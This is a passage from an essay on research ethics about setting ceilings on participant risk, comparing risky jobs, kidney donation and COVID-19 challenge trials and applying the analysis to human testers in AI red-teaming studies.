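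If the opponents of a ceiling are right, recruitment matters more, because the company has to show that the people taking large risks are willing. It should describe the material before they accept the job and, if they stop, pay them for the time they have worked. If the risk is high, Steel's condition suggests looking for testers who care about the outcome.

Resnik's concern about understanding is a reason to let applicants see a sample of the worst material before they decide. If nobody knows how several weeks of it will affect people, the company can start with a few days and follow up with those testers before extending the work. Różyńska's argument is a reason for the committee not to take the company's word for any of this. The committee should see the records from earlier rounds and talk to former testers, so the company must release them from their promises of secrecy. It should also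 insist that someone outside the company be able to halt the study. Public trust is a poor basis for a ceiling on confidential work, but a committee can make the study less confidential by requiring the company to publish how many testers it harmed.

If Segal and Wendler are right, neither secrecy nor a higher fee raises the ceiling. The ceiling would also hold whether or not the Common Rule applies, because a company's contractor has no more power to consent to serious harm than a volunteer in a university laboratory. If a developer believes an emergency justifies exceeding the ceiling, it should have to persuade a public authority rather than a board it pays.

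## Setting the number by comparison with dangerous occupations

Segal and Wendler leave the exact limit to reasonable, informed people, who still need something to reason from. Most writers who want a number look at the risks that society already lets adults take for other people's benefit, and argue that research should meet the same standard. Nord‐Bronzyk and colleagues call this the consistency approach. A committee that uses it has five things to do:

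1. Choose a comparator, an accepted activity such as firefighting or kidney donation.
2. Justify the choice by showing that the activity resembles the study in the ways that matter morally, and that there is good reason to permit it.
3. Find the comparator's risk and its denominator, which might be a year, an operation or a fire.
4. Convert that risk to the length of the study.
5. Adjust the result for the differences that remain.

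The committee should finish all five before it looks at the study's estimated risk, because accepted risks vary so widely that anyone who already wants to approve the study can find one to match.

### Choosing and justifying a comparator

The philosopher Alex London has developed the most systematic version of this method, which he calls the Integrative Approach. He starts from basic interests, which people share whatever else they want from life, such as an interest in keeping the physical and mental capacities they need to pursue any plan. London thinks a community owes equal concern to everyone's basic interests, an idea that *SARS-CoV-2 challenge studies* lists among the usual grounds for a ceiling on risk. He therefore requires that a study's net risks to those interests be no greater than the risks society permits in similar activities, where some people accept danger to serve others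 and public bodies monitor the level of danger.

This requirement rules out many possible comparisons. Skydiving doesn't meet it because nobody else benefits. Logging is doubtful, since loggers produce timber for sale and few of them take the job to help strangers. Organ donation and volunteer firefighting clearly meet it.

*Human Challenge Studies to Accelerate Coronavirus Vaccine Licensure* (Eyal, Lipsitch and Smith, 2020) used similar comparators in proposing to infect volunteers with the new coronavirus. It cited volunteer firefighters, relatives who donate organs, and people emergency medical services could invite to volunteer that spring. It also cited healthy volunteers in drug toxicity trials and earlier challenge trials. These trial volunteers are weaker comparators, because they show only that a new study matches what other ethics committees have approved.

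*Pandemic ethics* (Chappell and Singer, 2020) used the comparison to argue for allowing risky research. Under its principle of risk parity, if society may expose some people (such as health workers or the economically vulnerable) to a level of risk in order to reduce the overall harm from a virus, then researchers may expose fully informed volunteers to a comparable risk in promising research on that virus. Chappell and Singer argue that a risk is no worse morally because it arises in a study and, if anything, is easier to justify there, because the volunteer agreed to it, while employers or governments forced many others to bear the pandemic's burdens. They used the principle to defend running challenge trials, letting promising treatments skip animal tests, and researching the use of a low dose of the virus to try to cause a mild illness followed by immunity.

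Risk parity permits in research any risk that society rightly permits elsewhere, but it doesn't set a ceiling on its own because it leaves open whether researchers may go further. London's test forbids research risks greater than those permitted elsewhere. A committee that accepts both principles can treat the risk of the comparison activity as its ceiling.

Parity with another group also justifies a risk only if it was permissible to expose that group to it. Many hospitals sent nurses to treat COVID-19 patients without proper masks, but that doesn't make it acceptable to put a volunteer in equal danger. An AI developer would make the same mistake if it defended a red-teaming study by pointing out that content moderators already read violent material for a living.

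Steuwer (2024), in *The Challenge for Coronavirus Vaccine Testing*, accepts parity but adds a limit, because helping a volunteer take a risk is different from not stopping her. In Steuwer's example, someone might save a burning skyscraper by running into the basement, where she would almost certainly die. Bystanders may have no right to stop her, but they should not equip her. Likewise, researchers may ask for moderate sacrifices but not excessive or pointless ones. This is a reason to prefer comparators in which somebody else helps to create the danger, such as kidney donation, where a surgeon has to justify removing a healthy person's kidney, or firefighting, where a chief has to justify sending in a crew.

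### Accepted risks and their denominators

American figures for deaths at work come mainly from the Bureau of Labor Statistics. For 2023 it reported 3.5 deaths from injury per 100,000 full-time workers across all occupations, 98.9 among loggers, and 86.9 among fishing and hunting workers. Logging has had one of the highest rates for decades. *Working Lifetime Risk of Occupational Fatal Injury* (Fosbroke, Kisner and Myers, 1997) used death certificates from 1990 and 1991 and found a rate of about 144 per 100,000 for timber cutting and logging.

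Firefighters die at work less often than their reputation suggests. Weiden, Banauch and colleagues report a yearly rate of 9.3 deaths per 100,000 American firefighters in 2000–2002, against 4.2 for the whole workforce. Fosbroke, Kisner and Myers found nearly the same rate for firefighters, 9.4, a decade earlier. In their data, heavy truck drivers died at three times the firefighters' rate, and taxi drivers and chauffeurs at more than three times. A committee that chooses firefighters for comparison because they are heroic will therefore set a lower ceiling than one that chooses taxi drivers.

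The figure for 2000–2002 also leaves out the 343 New York firefighters who died on September 11, 2001. Including them would raise it to about 40 per 100,000. Because one disaster can quadruple a rate, a committee should prefer an average over many years and check which deaths the statisticians excluded.

The best data on a comparable risk taken to help others come from living kidney donors. In *Thirty-Year Trends in Perioperative Mortality Risk for Living Kidney Donors*, Massie, Motter and colleagues (2024) examined the records of 164,593 Americans who donated a kidney between 1993 and 2022. Thirty-six of them died within 90 days, half of those in the first week. The rate was about 3 deaths per 10,000 donations in each of the first two decades, then fell to 0.9 per 10,000 between 2013 and 2022. By then, surgeons had almost entirely replaced open surgery with keyhole surgery and had become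 better at selecting and caring for donors. The latest rate is based on only five deaths among 58,656 donors, so the true risk could plausibly be from 0.3 to 2.0 per 10,000. The study counted deaths from any cause, including one homicide, so the operation did not cause all of them.

Soldiers and astronauts are less useful comparisons. Nord‐Bronzyk and colleagues cite 37.6 deaths per 100,000 person-years for military personnel, but an average over a whole force is a poor guide to the risk that any particular soldier accepted. They also quote 1Day Sooner's estimate that a healthy volunteer's risk of dying in a COVID-19 challenge trial was about 1 in 10,000. 1Day Sooner described this as a third of the risk of donating a kidney and 1/500 of the risk of going into space. The first comparison is out of date, since donors now face about the same risk as those volunteers. The second implies that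 an astronaut's risk is about 1 in 20, but doesn't specify whether that is per flight or over a career. Two of the 135 space shuttle flights killed their crews, which is about 1.5% per flight, and the risk over a career would depend on how often someone flew.

Britain's Health and Safety Executive treats a 1 in 1,000 risk of death per year as the boundary between what workers might just tolerate and what is unacceptable for all but exceptional groups. The US Supreme Court used the same fraction in a 1980 case about benzene in the workplace, but for lifetime risk. According to the National Research Council's *Review of Acceptable Cancer Risk Levels* (2004), the court suggested that a 1 in 1,000 risk of cancer from a worker's occupation is significant. The Institute of Medicine's *Risk Acceptance and Responsibilities in Human Spaceflight and Terrestrial Activities* describes that figure as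 the "plainly unacceptable" end of the court's range, with 1 in a billion as the "plainly acceptable" end. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) has treated 1 in 1,000 as enough danger to justify a safety standard, so the figure is closer to a trigger for regulation than to a maximum.

The table puts all the figures on the same scale. Its last column gives the risk for a study of 156 hours, or four working weeks of 39 hours.

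| Comparator or limit | Deaths per 100,000 | Counted per | Deaths per 100,000 for a 156-hour study |
|---|---|---|---|
| All American workers, 2023 | 3.5 | full-time year | 0.3 |
| American loggers, 2023 | 98.9 | full-time year | 7.7 |
| American fishing and hunting workers, 2023 | 86.9 | full-time year | 6.8 |
| American firefighters, 2000–2002 (Weiden and colleagues) | 9.3 | year | 0.7 |
| Firefighters (Nord‐Bronzyk and colleagues) | 3.4 | fire | no conversion |
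| Military personnel (Nord‐Bronzyk and colleagues) | 37.6 | person-year | 2.9 |
| American kidney donors, 2013–2022 (Massie and colleagues) | 9 | donation | 9 (one-off risk) |
| Space shuttle crews | about 1,500 | flight | about 1,500 (one-off risk) |
| British limit for workers | 100 | year | 7.8 |
| US Supreme Court's significant risk | 100 | 45-year working life | 0.2 |

### Converting the risk to the length of a study

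The Bureau of Labor Statistics defines a full-time year as 2,000 hours. If *R* is the risk of death in such a year and a study takes *h* hours, the matching risk for the study is

1 − (1 − *R*)^(*h*/2000)

For small risks this is almost exactly *R* × *h*/2000. Loggers currently die at a rate of about 100 per 100,000 full-time years. A 156-hour study takes up 156/2000, or 7.8%, of a full-time year, so the matching risk at that rate is 7.8 in 100,000, or about 1 in 13,000.

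Fosbroke and colleagues used the same formula, with 45 years as the exponent, to convert yearly death rates into the risk of death over a working life. At 100 deaths per 100,000 workers a year, that risk is 4.4%. They caution that the formula assumes the risk is constant from year to year, and that it gives an average for an occupation rather than a prediction for any one worker. The hourly conversion also assumes that danger is spread evenly across the working day, which isn't true for firefighters, who spend many hours at the station and a few in burning buildings.

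The period used for the comparison can decide whether a study passes. Suppose a four-week misuse study involves laboratory work with toxic chemicals, and each participant's risk of death is 5 in 100,000. The study passes if the limit is a firefighter's risk over a working life, about 420 in 100,000, or over one year, 9.3 in 100,000. But it fails if the limit is a firefighter's risk over four weeks, 0.7 in 100,000, because its risk is about seven times higher.

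It also fails when compared with the figure of 3.4 deaths per 100,000 fires. The risk to any one firefighter at a typical fire is much lower than that, because the figure is for deaths per fire and several firefighters attend each one.

The two regulators' limits differ just as sharply. Scaled to four weeks, the British limit is 7.8 in 100,000, and the study's risk is below it. The Supreme Court's figure scales to less than 0.2 in 100,000, and the study's risk is nearly thirty times that. A sponsor who says only that its study is "below the 1 in 1,000 that regulators accept" has left out the most important part of the comparison, which is the period each limit covers.

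Nord‐Bronzyk and colleagues ask whether committees should count risk by the day, the year or the lifetime. They suggest that lifetime risks may suit challenge trials, because a person usually takes part only once. They also consider a middle option, which is to count risk over the period when it is raised. Lifetime figures seem too generous. A firefighter who accepts a career's worth of risk also gets a career in return, and nothing stops a red-teamer from joining another study next month and being allowed a second lifetime's worth of risk.

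Scaling risk strictly by time makes the opposite mistake for one-off events. Dividing a kidney donor's risk by her hours in the operating theatre would make no sense. A better rule is to measure risk over whatever the person agrees to do. A donor agrees to a single operation, much as a participant agrees to a single study, so their risks can be compared directly. A logger agrees to ongoing work, so a study that resembles a job should be allowed only a share of the job's yearly risk, in proportion to the study's length.

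The committee should set a yearly limit for each person as well as a limit for each study, because risk adds up when someone takes part repeatedly. A contractor who joins twelve four-week rounds in a year, each with a risk of 8 in 100,000, runs a total risk of about 96 in 100,000. That is as dangerous as a year of logging, even though each round was within the limit for a single study. To apply the yearly limit, the company should keep track of who has worked on earlier rounds.

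### Resnik's 1% and the kidney biopsy

Resnik's 1% limit on the chance of serious harm is the best-known number in the debate. He counts death, permanent disability, and severe illness or injury as serious harm. He allows an exception if the study addresses a compelling public health or social problem and the risk is only slightly above 1%. He wants outside experts to help the committee assess such cases.

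Nord‐Bronzyk and colleagues say he arrives at the 1% figure "rather opaquely". They note that he compares medical procedures, everyday activities and occupations, and that 1% is close to an American's 1 in 95 lifetime odds of dying in a car crash. The car-crash comparison would be a poor justification, because governments spend heavily to reduce road deaths and nobody takes a lifetime of driving risk in a single month.

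Whether 1% is too high depends on how much of that risk is risk of death. A 1% risk of death is about the same as the risk from ten years of logging, and more than 100 times the risk of dying from donating a kidney. The limit would be much easier to defend if nearly all of the 1% were severe illness from which people recover. The source already quoted on COVID-19 trials lists a 1% risk of death among the thresholds people have suggested. That threshold is far looser than Resnik's rule, because his 1% also has to cover disability and severe illness.

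Even on Resnik's definition, 1% is well above what committees normally approve. In the review of 276 challenge trials, fewer than 0.2% of participants had serious adverse events, and Nord‐Bronzyk and colleagues suggest treating any trial above that rate as higher-risk. A committee could keep 1% as an outer limit on all serious harm combined, but it needs a separate and much lower limit for death.

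Segal and Wendler compare the risks of research biopsies with those of organ donation. Researchers studying kidney disease need small tissue samples from healthy people as well as from patients, and doctors take these samples by biopsy. Segal and Wendler put the risk of death at 0.0125% to 0.3% for a kidney biopsy and 0.03% to 0.06% for donating a kidney. They justify the comparison by arguing that only the size of the net risk matters to consent, whatever the type of harm or the setting. If people can consent to the risk of donation, they can also consent to a similar risk from a biopsy. On this view, a committee could also use kidney donation to judge a study that has nothing to do with kidneys.

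The ranges overlap, but the top of the biopsy range is five times the top of the donation range. Segal and Wendler point out that the biopsy figures come from people with kidney disease, and that healthy volunteers may be safer. A larger problem is that their donation figures predate the fall in donor deaths that Massie and colleagues reported. At 0.9 deaths per 10,000, or 0.009%, donation now looks safer than even the lowest estimate for biopsy, though both figures are uncertain enough that the lowest-risk biopsies may still match it.

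A ceiling should not fall just because surgeons have become better at their jobs. It concerns how much danger one person may accept for another, and doctors, donors and regulators openly accepted a risk of about 3 in 10,000 for years. One could argue that people accept donation only because doctors have made it as safe as they can, but the duty to minimise risk already covers that. Doctors, donors and regulators also still accept a higher risk than the average for some donors. Over the full thirty years, male donors died at a rate of 4 per 10,000 and female donors at 1 per 10,000, and hospitals did not turn men away.

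A committee could therefore start from 3 in 10,000 and adjust it. It might cut the figure by two thirds, to 1 in 10,000, because a study may find nothing useful, whereas a kidney recipient is very likely to benefit. The size of the cut is a matter of judgment. But the result is close to a donor's present risk, and not far above the risk of a month's logging or the British limit scaled to four weeks, so the committee would not be relying on a single comparison. A risk of death of 1 in 10,000 per participant per study is a reasonable working ceiling.

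### Objections to the comparison

A risk is not necessarily acceptable just because a society accepts it. Resnik concedes this, and Nord‐Bronzyk and colleagues give exploitative contracts and unsafe workplaces as examples. Official limits can be doubted for the same reason. The National Research Council reports that OSHA has not regulated workplace carcinogens below a lifetime risk of 1 in 1,000, largely because going lower was not technically feasible. Its limit for acrylonitrile, an industrial chemical, left workers with an estimated risk of 39 in 1,000. OSHA called such risks acceptable but did not claim that they were insignificant.

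In many dangerous jobs, perhaps nobody has made an ethical decision about how much risk is acceptable. When NASA asked the Institute of Medicine for principles to govern long space missions, the institute's committee looked for a framework in other high-risk occupations. It found none that applied directly and wholly to astronauts, and noted that occupations differ greatly in how far they document their ethical principles.

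A committee can also set the maximum acceptable risk too low. Some philosophers think people should sometimes be free to donate both kidneys, and if they are right, a committee that copies medicine's caution will make this mistake.

The best comparators are activities whose risks people have examined closely, such as kidney donation. Transplant programmes screen donors and ask for their consent, American hospitals must report a donor's death within 72 hours of learning of it, and doctors publish and debate the results. A committee can also apply Segal and Wendler's theory of consent by asking whether people are better off with the power to accept that much risk. Neither safeguard proves that 3 in 10,000 was right, but a risk that people still accept after decades of open scrutiny is better evidence of what is acceptable than one that nobody has questioned.

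Logging and fishing do worse on this test. Some people take these jobs because they have few other choices, and the law often protects them poorly. Fosbroke and colleagues note that American states generally did not require commercial fishing businesses or farms to carry workers' compensation insurance. A high death rate in such an industry may be evidence of neglect. The death rate for loggers is still useful as a warning, because it is hard to defend a study that is more dangerous than a job regulators are trying to make safer. But a committee that has based its limit on better comparators should not raise it because of that death rate. Nor should it set a higher limit for testers in countries where work is more dangerous, because a company could then expose testers to more risk by recruiting abroad.

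#### What workers get in return

Workers in well-regulated jobs receive protections and benefits that study participants usually lack. The Institute of Medicine describes exposure limits, protective equipment, training, fitness tests, and compensation for lost wages and medical costs after an injury. Some protections last for years, such as the regular chest X-rays that American mine operators must offer underground coal miners. A miner with black lung disease may also transfer to a less dusty mine. Many workers have a union to bargain over safety. Pay is also part of what makes a logger's risk acceptable, because American regulators have presumed that workers will accept higher risks in exchange for an income. Ethics committees ignore payment when they judge risk, so this justification doesn't apply to studies.

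Comparisons with people who take risks without pay avoid the problem of pay. Kidney donors are the clearest case, and volunteer firefighters would be another if better figures existed. ISHN's *NIOSH research highlights hazards of volunteering* reports that 501 Americans died from injuries while volunteering between 1993 and 2002, and that 185 of them were firefighters. We can't calculate a death rate from these figures without the number of volunteers or the hours they worked.

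The sponsor can make up for the other differences. If loggers have injury insurance and red-teamers do not, the sponsor can buy it for them. It can also limit their hours with the worst material, offer them other work at the same pay if they begin to struggle, and pay for health checks after the study ends. A committee that compares a study with a regulated job should require the job's protections before it allows the job's level of risk. Workers often cannot waive those protections even if they want to, which gives some support for a risk ceiling that a participant's consent does not raise.

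#### Who benefits, and how surely

Nord‐Bronzyk and colleagues object to comparing challenge trials with firefighting because the benefits of the trials are less certain and further removed. The same objection applies to red-teaming studies, since nobody can name the person a study will save, whereas a firefighter can see the building and may hear the people inside.

The beneficiaries of research are anonymous, but so were the people firefighters would save when society decided how much risk firefighters should take. A town decides how many firefighters to hire and what dangers to train them for long before anyone knows whose house will burn, and recruits accept the job on the same terms. The objection that the benefit of research is uncertain is harder to answer, and it is the reason for cutting the donor's figure from 3 in 10,000 to 1 in 10,000. Committees could make a smaller cut if a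 test's sponsor has promised to fix the problems it finds, and a larger one if nobody may act on the results.

Steuwer thinks that high risks to a participant need more than a small chance of success, even when success would prevent a catastrophe. In Steuwer's example, researchers believe that experimenting on a living lung, taken from a patient who will almost certainly die, has a very small chance of ending a pandemic at once. The expected benefit may be enormous, but Steuwer thinks the sacrifice is plainly excessive. The same reasoning applies to a developer that tries to justify high risks to participants by multiplying a remote chance of preventing disaster by the number of people alive.

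#### Harm that death rates leave out

For AI studies, the most serious gap in this comparison is psychological harm. A red-teamer is about as likely to die at work as any other office worker, so her study would meet a ceiling on the risk of death even if one tester in ten developed post-traumatic stress disorder. Occupational statistics would also miss some deaths that result from psychological harm. Fosbroke and colleagues counted only deaths that a certificate attributed to an injury at work, which would leave out a content moderator who killed herself at home after months of reading about abuse.

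A committee can also use this method for harms other than death. For example, it can compare rates of psychiatric illness if it finds occupations in which people face similar material. The section on red-teaming covers possible examples. Segal and Wendler claim that only the size of the net risk matters, which suggests that a committee could put deaths and psychiatric illness on one scale. The committee would have to decide how many cases of lasting illness are as bad as one death, because tables of dangerous jobs don't include that comparison.

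## Estimating a study's risk and checking it against the ceiling

A committee can check a study against two limits: a risk of death of 1 in 10,000 per participant, and Resnik's outer limit of 1% for all serious harm combined. To do this, it needs an estimate of the study's risk and some idea of how wrong that estimate could be.

### Building the estimate

Researchers should begin by listing everything the study does to people and every way each step could hurt them. Then they should grade each harm by severity. In 2010 Annette Rid, Ezekiel Emanuel and David Wendler proposed a scale with seven levels, from negligible to catastrophic. A committee can use it to compare the chance of a major harm in the study with the chance of a major harm in the comparator, and then do the same at the other levels, so it doesn't have to decide how many cases of lasting illness are as bad as one death. This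 table applies the levels to examples from AI studies.

| Level | Possible example in an AI study |
|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | Brief irritation with a chatbot |
| 2. Small | An evening's upset after reading abusive text |
| 3. Moderate | Two weeks of bad sleep and intrusive images |
| 4. Significant | Anxiety that needs months of treatment, though the person can still work |
| 5. Major | Post-traumatic stress disorder that keeps the person off work for a year |
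| 6. Severe | Permanent loss of sight in a laboratory accident |
| 7. Catastrophic | Death |

The top three levels correspond roughly to serious harm. Level 4 is debatable, and the committee should decide whether it counts as serious harm before anyone fills in the probabilities, because level 4 harms may be common enough to determine whether the study passes.

Next, the researchers assign a probability to each harm and record the source of that probability. Earlier studies of the same kind are the best source. If there are none, the researchers can use figures from an occupation with similar exposures. If those are also unavailable, they can use specialists' estimates, given as a range.

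They then subtract any direct benefit of each procedure from that procedure's own risk, as in the component analysis that Bernabe and colleagues describe. If benefits were pooled across the study, a sponsor could offset a distressing task by adding a free health check.

Finally, they add up the remaining risks. Suppose a study has three procedures with risks of serious harm of 0.4%, 0.3% and 0.5%. Each is well under the 1% ceiling, but the total is 1.2%, so the study fails.

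Sponsors sometimes also want to subtract the risk participants would have run anyway. Eyal and colleagues argued for this in COVID-19 challenge trials because many volunteers would probably catch the virus eventually, so the trial might only hasten an infection. If infection carries a risk *r* and the volunteer has a chance *b* of catching the virus anyway, the added risk is *r* × (1 − *b*). With a risk of 1 in 10,000 and a 60% chance of catching the virus anyway, the added risk is 0.4 in 10,000. *SARS-CoV-2 challenge studies* replies that this reduction is small in absolute terms for healthy young adults, and that pursuing it would push trials into places where hospitals were already overwhelmed.

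The subtraction also works only if the study's exposure replaces the later one. An infection may do that by leaving the volunteer immune, at least for a while. Reading violent text in a study doesn't spare anybody from reading it in their next job, so a red-teaming sponsor shouldn't make this subtraction.

### Why unfamiliar risks look larger

Segal and Wendler warn that people overrate unfamiliar dangers, and this applies to anyone who estimates the probabilities, including specialists. People think an event is more likely when they can easily picture it, and one chatbot user's breakdown is much easier to picture than thousands of uneventful conversations. They also fear a danger more when they can't control it or don't understand how it works. Driving frightens them less than it should because they have done it so often without being hurt.

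Some people interviewed for *Mixed-methods study assessing the acceptability and feasibility of Human Challenge Studies*, a British study carried out during the pandemic, were unwilling to join a COVID-19 challenge trial simply because scientists knew so little about the virus. But unfamiliarity doesn't always make people cautious. Another interviewee, aged 46, expected to be fine if infected because they were slim, fit and careful about diet.

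Estimates can also be too high because they use rates from people who face greater risk than the study's participants. Early in the pandemic, some critics argued that challenge trials would be too dangerous, citing a 0.03% risk of death and a 1.1% risk of hospital admission. Nord‐Bronzyk and colleagues point out that these figures described infections in the community, where nobody had screened out vulnerable people or was monitoring for early symptoms.

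It helps if several people write down their estimates separately before comparing them, and if they use counts, such as 3 in 1,000, which are easier to judge than small percentages. They can also put the comparator through the same worksheet as the study, since a list of every way a kidney donation could go wrong is alarming too. The committee shouldn't lower the estimate to correct for bias, because an unfamiliar study may carry a danger that nobody has listed. When there is little evidence, it is safer to check the top of the range against the ceiling.

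### What a clean record proves

A sponsor may cite similar past studies in which nobody was seriously harmed. This is stronger evidence of low risk if more people took part.

Suppose each participant has the same probability *p* of serious harm. The chance that *n* participants all escape it is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest risk that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set that chance to 5%:

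(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

If none of *n* participants suffers a serious harm, 3/*n* is an upper 95% bound on the risk. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the true risk were higher than 3/*n*, the chance of seeing no serious harm in *n* people would be less than 5%. A sponsor therefore needs about 300 participants without a serious harm to support a claim that the risk is below 1%, and about 30,000 without a death to support a claim that the risk of death is below 1 in 10,000.

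Most studies are far too small for either. Williams, in *First COVID-19 Human Challenge Trial Reveals Uneven Susceptibility*, writes that researchers reported no safety issues among the trial's 36 young adults. Chiu and Hampshire (2025), two scientists involved in the work, add in *Response to comment about article ‘changes in memory and cognition’* that at least a year of follow-up found no serious adverse events. By the rule of three, seeing no such events in 36 people is compatible with a risk as high as 8%. Nobody thinks the risk was that high, because doctors had already seen the virus's effects in very large numbers of young people outside the trial. An AI developer with 36 unharmed testers usually has no such outside evidence.

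The rule assumes that researchers followed everyone up and would have noticed a serious harm. The sample size is the number of people rather than sessions, so thirty testers who each complete ten rounds count as thirty. Those testers may also be unusually resilient, since anyone who found the early rounds unbearable has probably left.

One harm raises the upper bound on the risk considerably, to about 4.7/*n*, and a second raises it to about 6.3/*n*. A sponsor with one serious harm among 300 participants can claim only that the risk is below 1.6%. To get back under 1%, it would need about 475 participants in total, with no further harm.

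### The safety record of challenge trials

Challenge trials offer a much bigger sample. *A Systematic Review of Human Challenge Trials, Designs, and Safety* (Adams-Phipps, Toomey and colleagues, 2022), cited earlier, covers 276 articles describing 308 studies published between 1980 and 2021, in which researchers exposed 15,046 people to a pathogen. It found 24 serious adverse events and no reported deaths or permanent damage.

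Nord‐Bronzyk and colleagues quote a figure of under 0.2%, which seems to come from dividing 24 serious events by 15,046 people to get 0.16%. But 97 of the studies gave no data on serious events. The right denominator for 23 of the events is 10,016 people, which makes the rate 0.23%. (The 24th event was among 146 people whom researchers had infected a second time.) This puts the average challenge trial slightly above the 0.2% threshold that Nord‐Bronzyk and colleagues suggest for calling a trial higher-risk.

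With 23 events among 10,016 people, the upper 95% bound on the rate is about 0.33%, well below 1%. Missing data probably don't change that conclusion. If serious events had been five times as common among the roughly 4,900 people in studies that didn't report on them, the overall rate would be about 0.5%.

Some cases went unpublished. Toomey, Adams-Phipps and colleagues (2025), in *An analysis of controlled human infection studies registered on ClinicalTrials.gov*, found five serious adverse events in the American trial registry that were missing from the associated articles. They included a fractured wrist and a pulmonary embolism, and the registry entries contained no discussion of whether the events were related to the infection. Jamrozik and Selgelid (2020), in *Human infection challenge studies in endemic settings and/or low-income and middle-income countries*, report that a researcher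 told them of a volunteer who apparently developed arthritis after a gut infection, a case that remains confidential. Staff of the campaign group 1Day Sooner led both reviews, but they openly acknowledged the gaps.

The estimated rate also depends on what counts as serious. The American drug regulator's definition of a serious adverse event includes any hospital admission and other "important medical events". The 24 therefore include two people with abnormal blood tests but no symptoms, and four with severe vomiting or diarrhoea. They also include two cases of inflamed heart muscle, one of them only probable, and a 21-year-old whose heart became enlarged, possibly because of the influenza he had been given. He was stable five years later. If only the three heart cases count as serious harm, the rate is 0.03%. If the committee counts symptoms that researchers graded as severe or worse, which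 often pass without a hospital visit, the rate is somewhere between 5.6% and 15.8% in the studies that graded them. A sponsor could honestly quote any of these numbers, so the committee has to fix the severity level first.

The average also hides large differences between diseases. In the norovirus studies that reported serious events, 4 of 163 people (2.5%) had one, compared with none of the 2,560 people given rhinovirus, a cause of the common cold. The average for all challenge trials would badly mislead a committee reviewing a norovirus trial.

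The risk of death is harder to estimate. With no deaths among 15,046 participants, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 2 in 10,000. If we count only participants in studies that reported on serious events, the bound is 3 in 10,000, which used to be the risk for kidney donors. Four decades of challenge trials are therefore not enough, on their own, to show that the average trial meets a ceiling of 1 in 10,000. Jamrozik and Selgelid estimate that more than 40,000 people have volunteered since the Second World War, which would be enough if there were a reliable record of what happened to all of them. Medical knowledge of the diseases is better evidence that most of these trials are below the ceiling, since healthy young adults hardly ever die of a cold, for example.

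### Risk to each person and harm in the whole study

Every participant's risk can be within the ceiling while the study as a whole is still likely to cause serious harm to someone. If *n* people each run a risk *p*, the chance of at least one serious harm is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. If each person's risk is 1%, a study with 100 participants has a 63% chance of at least one serious harm, and the expected number is one. With 1,000 participants, the expected number is ten, and at least one is almost certain.

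Committees need to look at both figures. They should compare the individual risk, *p*, with the ceiling, and use the expected total, *n* × *p*, to judge proportionality by asking whether the findings are worth one person's serious illness, or ten people's. They should ask it in those words, because "a 1% risk" makes it easy to forget that somebody will probably fall seriously ill. If the answer is yes, the sponsor should have the treatment and compensation ready before it enrols anyone.

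The formula assumes that harms to different participants are independent. AI studies can break that assumption, because participants may all be using the same model, and a faulty update could harm many of them at once. The expected number of harms stays the same, but they come in clusters. A committee can limit the damage by staggering when participants start.

### How the COVID-19 estimates moved

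Two estimates of the risk of death in a COVID-19 challenge trial differ by a factor of more than fifty. 1Day Sooner put it at about 1 in 10,000 for healthy people in their twenties. According to Nord‐Bronzyk and colleagues, Nir Eyal and David Wendler's *Assessing the risks of current COVID-19 challenge trials systematically* (2025) put it at 1 in 537,634 and concluded that the risk might even count as minimal for the people eligible to join. Both estimates are reasonable answers to different questions, so the gap between them does not make risk estimates worthless to a committee.

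Global Travel Media's *1Day Sooner Releases COVID-19 Mortality Risk Model for Human Challenge Trial Volunteers* (2020) announced the first estimate in November 2020, though Nord‐Bronzyk and colleagues date it to 2021. Britain and the United States had not yet begun vaccinating the public, and the Omicron variant was a year away. The model took the death rate among infected people in their twenties, 17.5 in 100,000, and divided it by 1.9 because volunteers would have no underlying illness, which gave about 9 in 100,000. This estimate left out any benefit from the medical care a trial would provide. The model gave about 3 in 100,000 on the assumption that volunteers would do as well as patients in the places with the lowest death rates.

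So part of the gap depends on whether the calculation allows for good care. If the 2025 estimate also allows for it, a factor of about 17 remains. Nord‐Bronzyk and colleagues attribute the fall to the virus now killing far fewer of the people it infects. Immunity from vaccines and earlier infections has contributed to that, as have better drugs.

The 2020 estimate was also less certain than it appeared. The death rate could plausibly have been as high as 23.3 in 100,000, and good health might have lowered it by a factor of only 1.3. Together, these figures give a risk of about 18 in 100,000, nearly twice the ceiling proposed in the last section. Because the virus was new, a committee should have checked this pessimistic figure, and it would then have had to refuse the trial unless the researchers could show that their screening and care would lower the risk.

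A third estimate shows how easily a risk can be calculated with the wrong denominator. *Risk, benefit, and social value in Covid-19 human challenge studies* reports that, by the time the British team submitted its protocol, data showed a risk of death of 1 in 250,000 for a healthy young volunteer. But the team had used an algorithm built on the general population, which combined the chance of catching the virus with the chance of dying from it. In a challenge trial the researchers deliberately expose volunteers to the virus, so only the chance of dying once infected matters. If one person in twenty had caught the virus over the period the algorithm covered, the risk for someone already infected would have been 1 in 12,500, close to 1Day Sooner's figure. The team worried that its method might overstate the risk for some groups, but including the chance of catching the virus would have understated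 it.

Estimates for different harms can move in opposite directions. According to the same history of the trials, the known risk of death fell during 2020 while the known risk of lasting illness rose, as doctors learned about long COVID. Chiu and Hampshire report that participants noticed no long-term effects, but their team found changes too slight to cause symptoms. Anyone updating an estimate therefore has to reassess every harm. AI studies need this reassessment at least every time the developer changes the model, because a risk measured on an earlier version may be a poor estimate of the risk from the current one.

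### Watching the study as it runs

Researchers can use the study itself to test their risk estimate if they collect the right data. They need to measure each participant's health before the study starts, or they won't be able to tell new problems from old ones. A comparison group also helps them judge which problems might have happened anyway. In the few challenge trials that reported on volunteers who hadn't been deliberately infected, between 10% and 17% of those volunteers had an adverse event.

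Follow-up has to last as long as the harm might take to appear. It also has to include people who drop out, since distress may be why they left. If 300 people enrol and researchers lose touch with 60, the rule of three applies at best to the other 240.

The committee should agree in advance on what will halt the study. One simple rule is to pause at the first serious harm. No new participants start, and no one continues the risky procedure, until independent reviewers have worked out what happened, whether the study caused it and whether others are in danger. Ending the study at that point would be too strict. With 150 participants, the chance of at least one serious harm is 78% if the true risk is exactly 1%, and 26% even if it is 0.2%, roughly the rate in challenge trials.

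The harder decision is when to stop for good. For 150 participants, these are the chances of reaching each number of serious harms:

| True risk per person | At least 1 | At least 2 | At least 3 | At least 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 26% | 4% | 0.4% | 0.03% |
| 1% | 78% | 44% | 19% | 6% |
| 3% | 99% | 94% | 83% | 66% |
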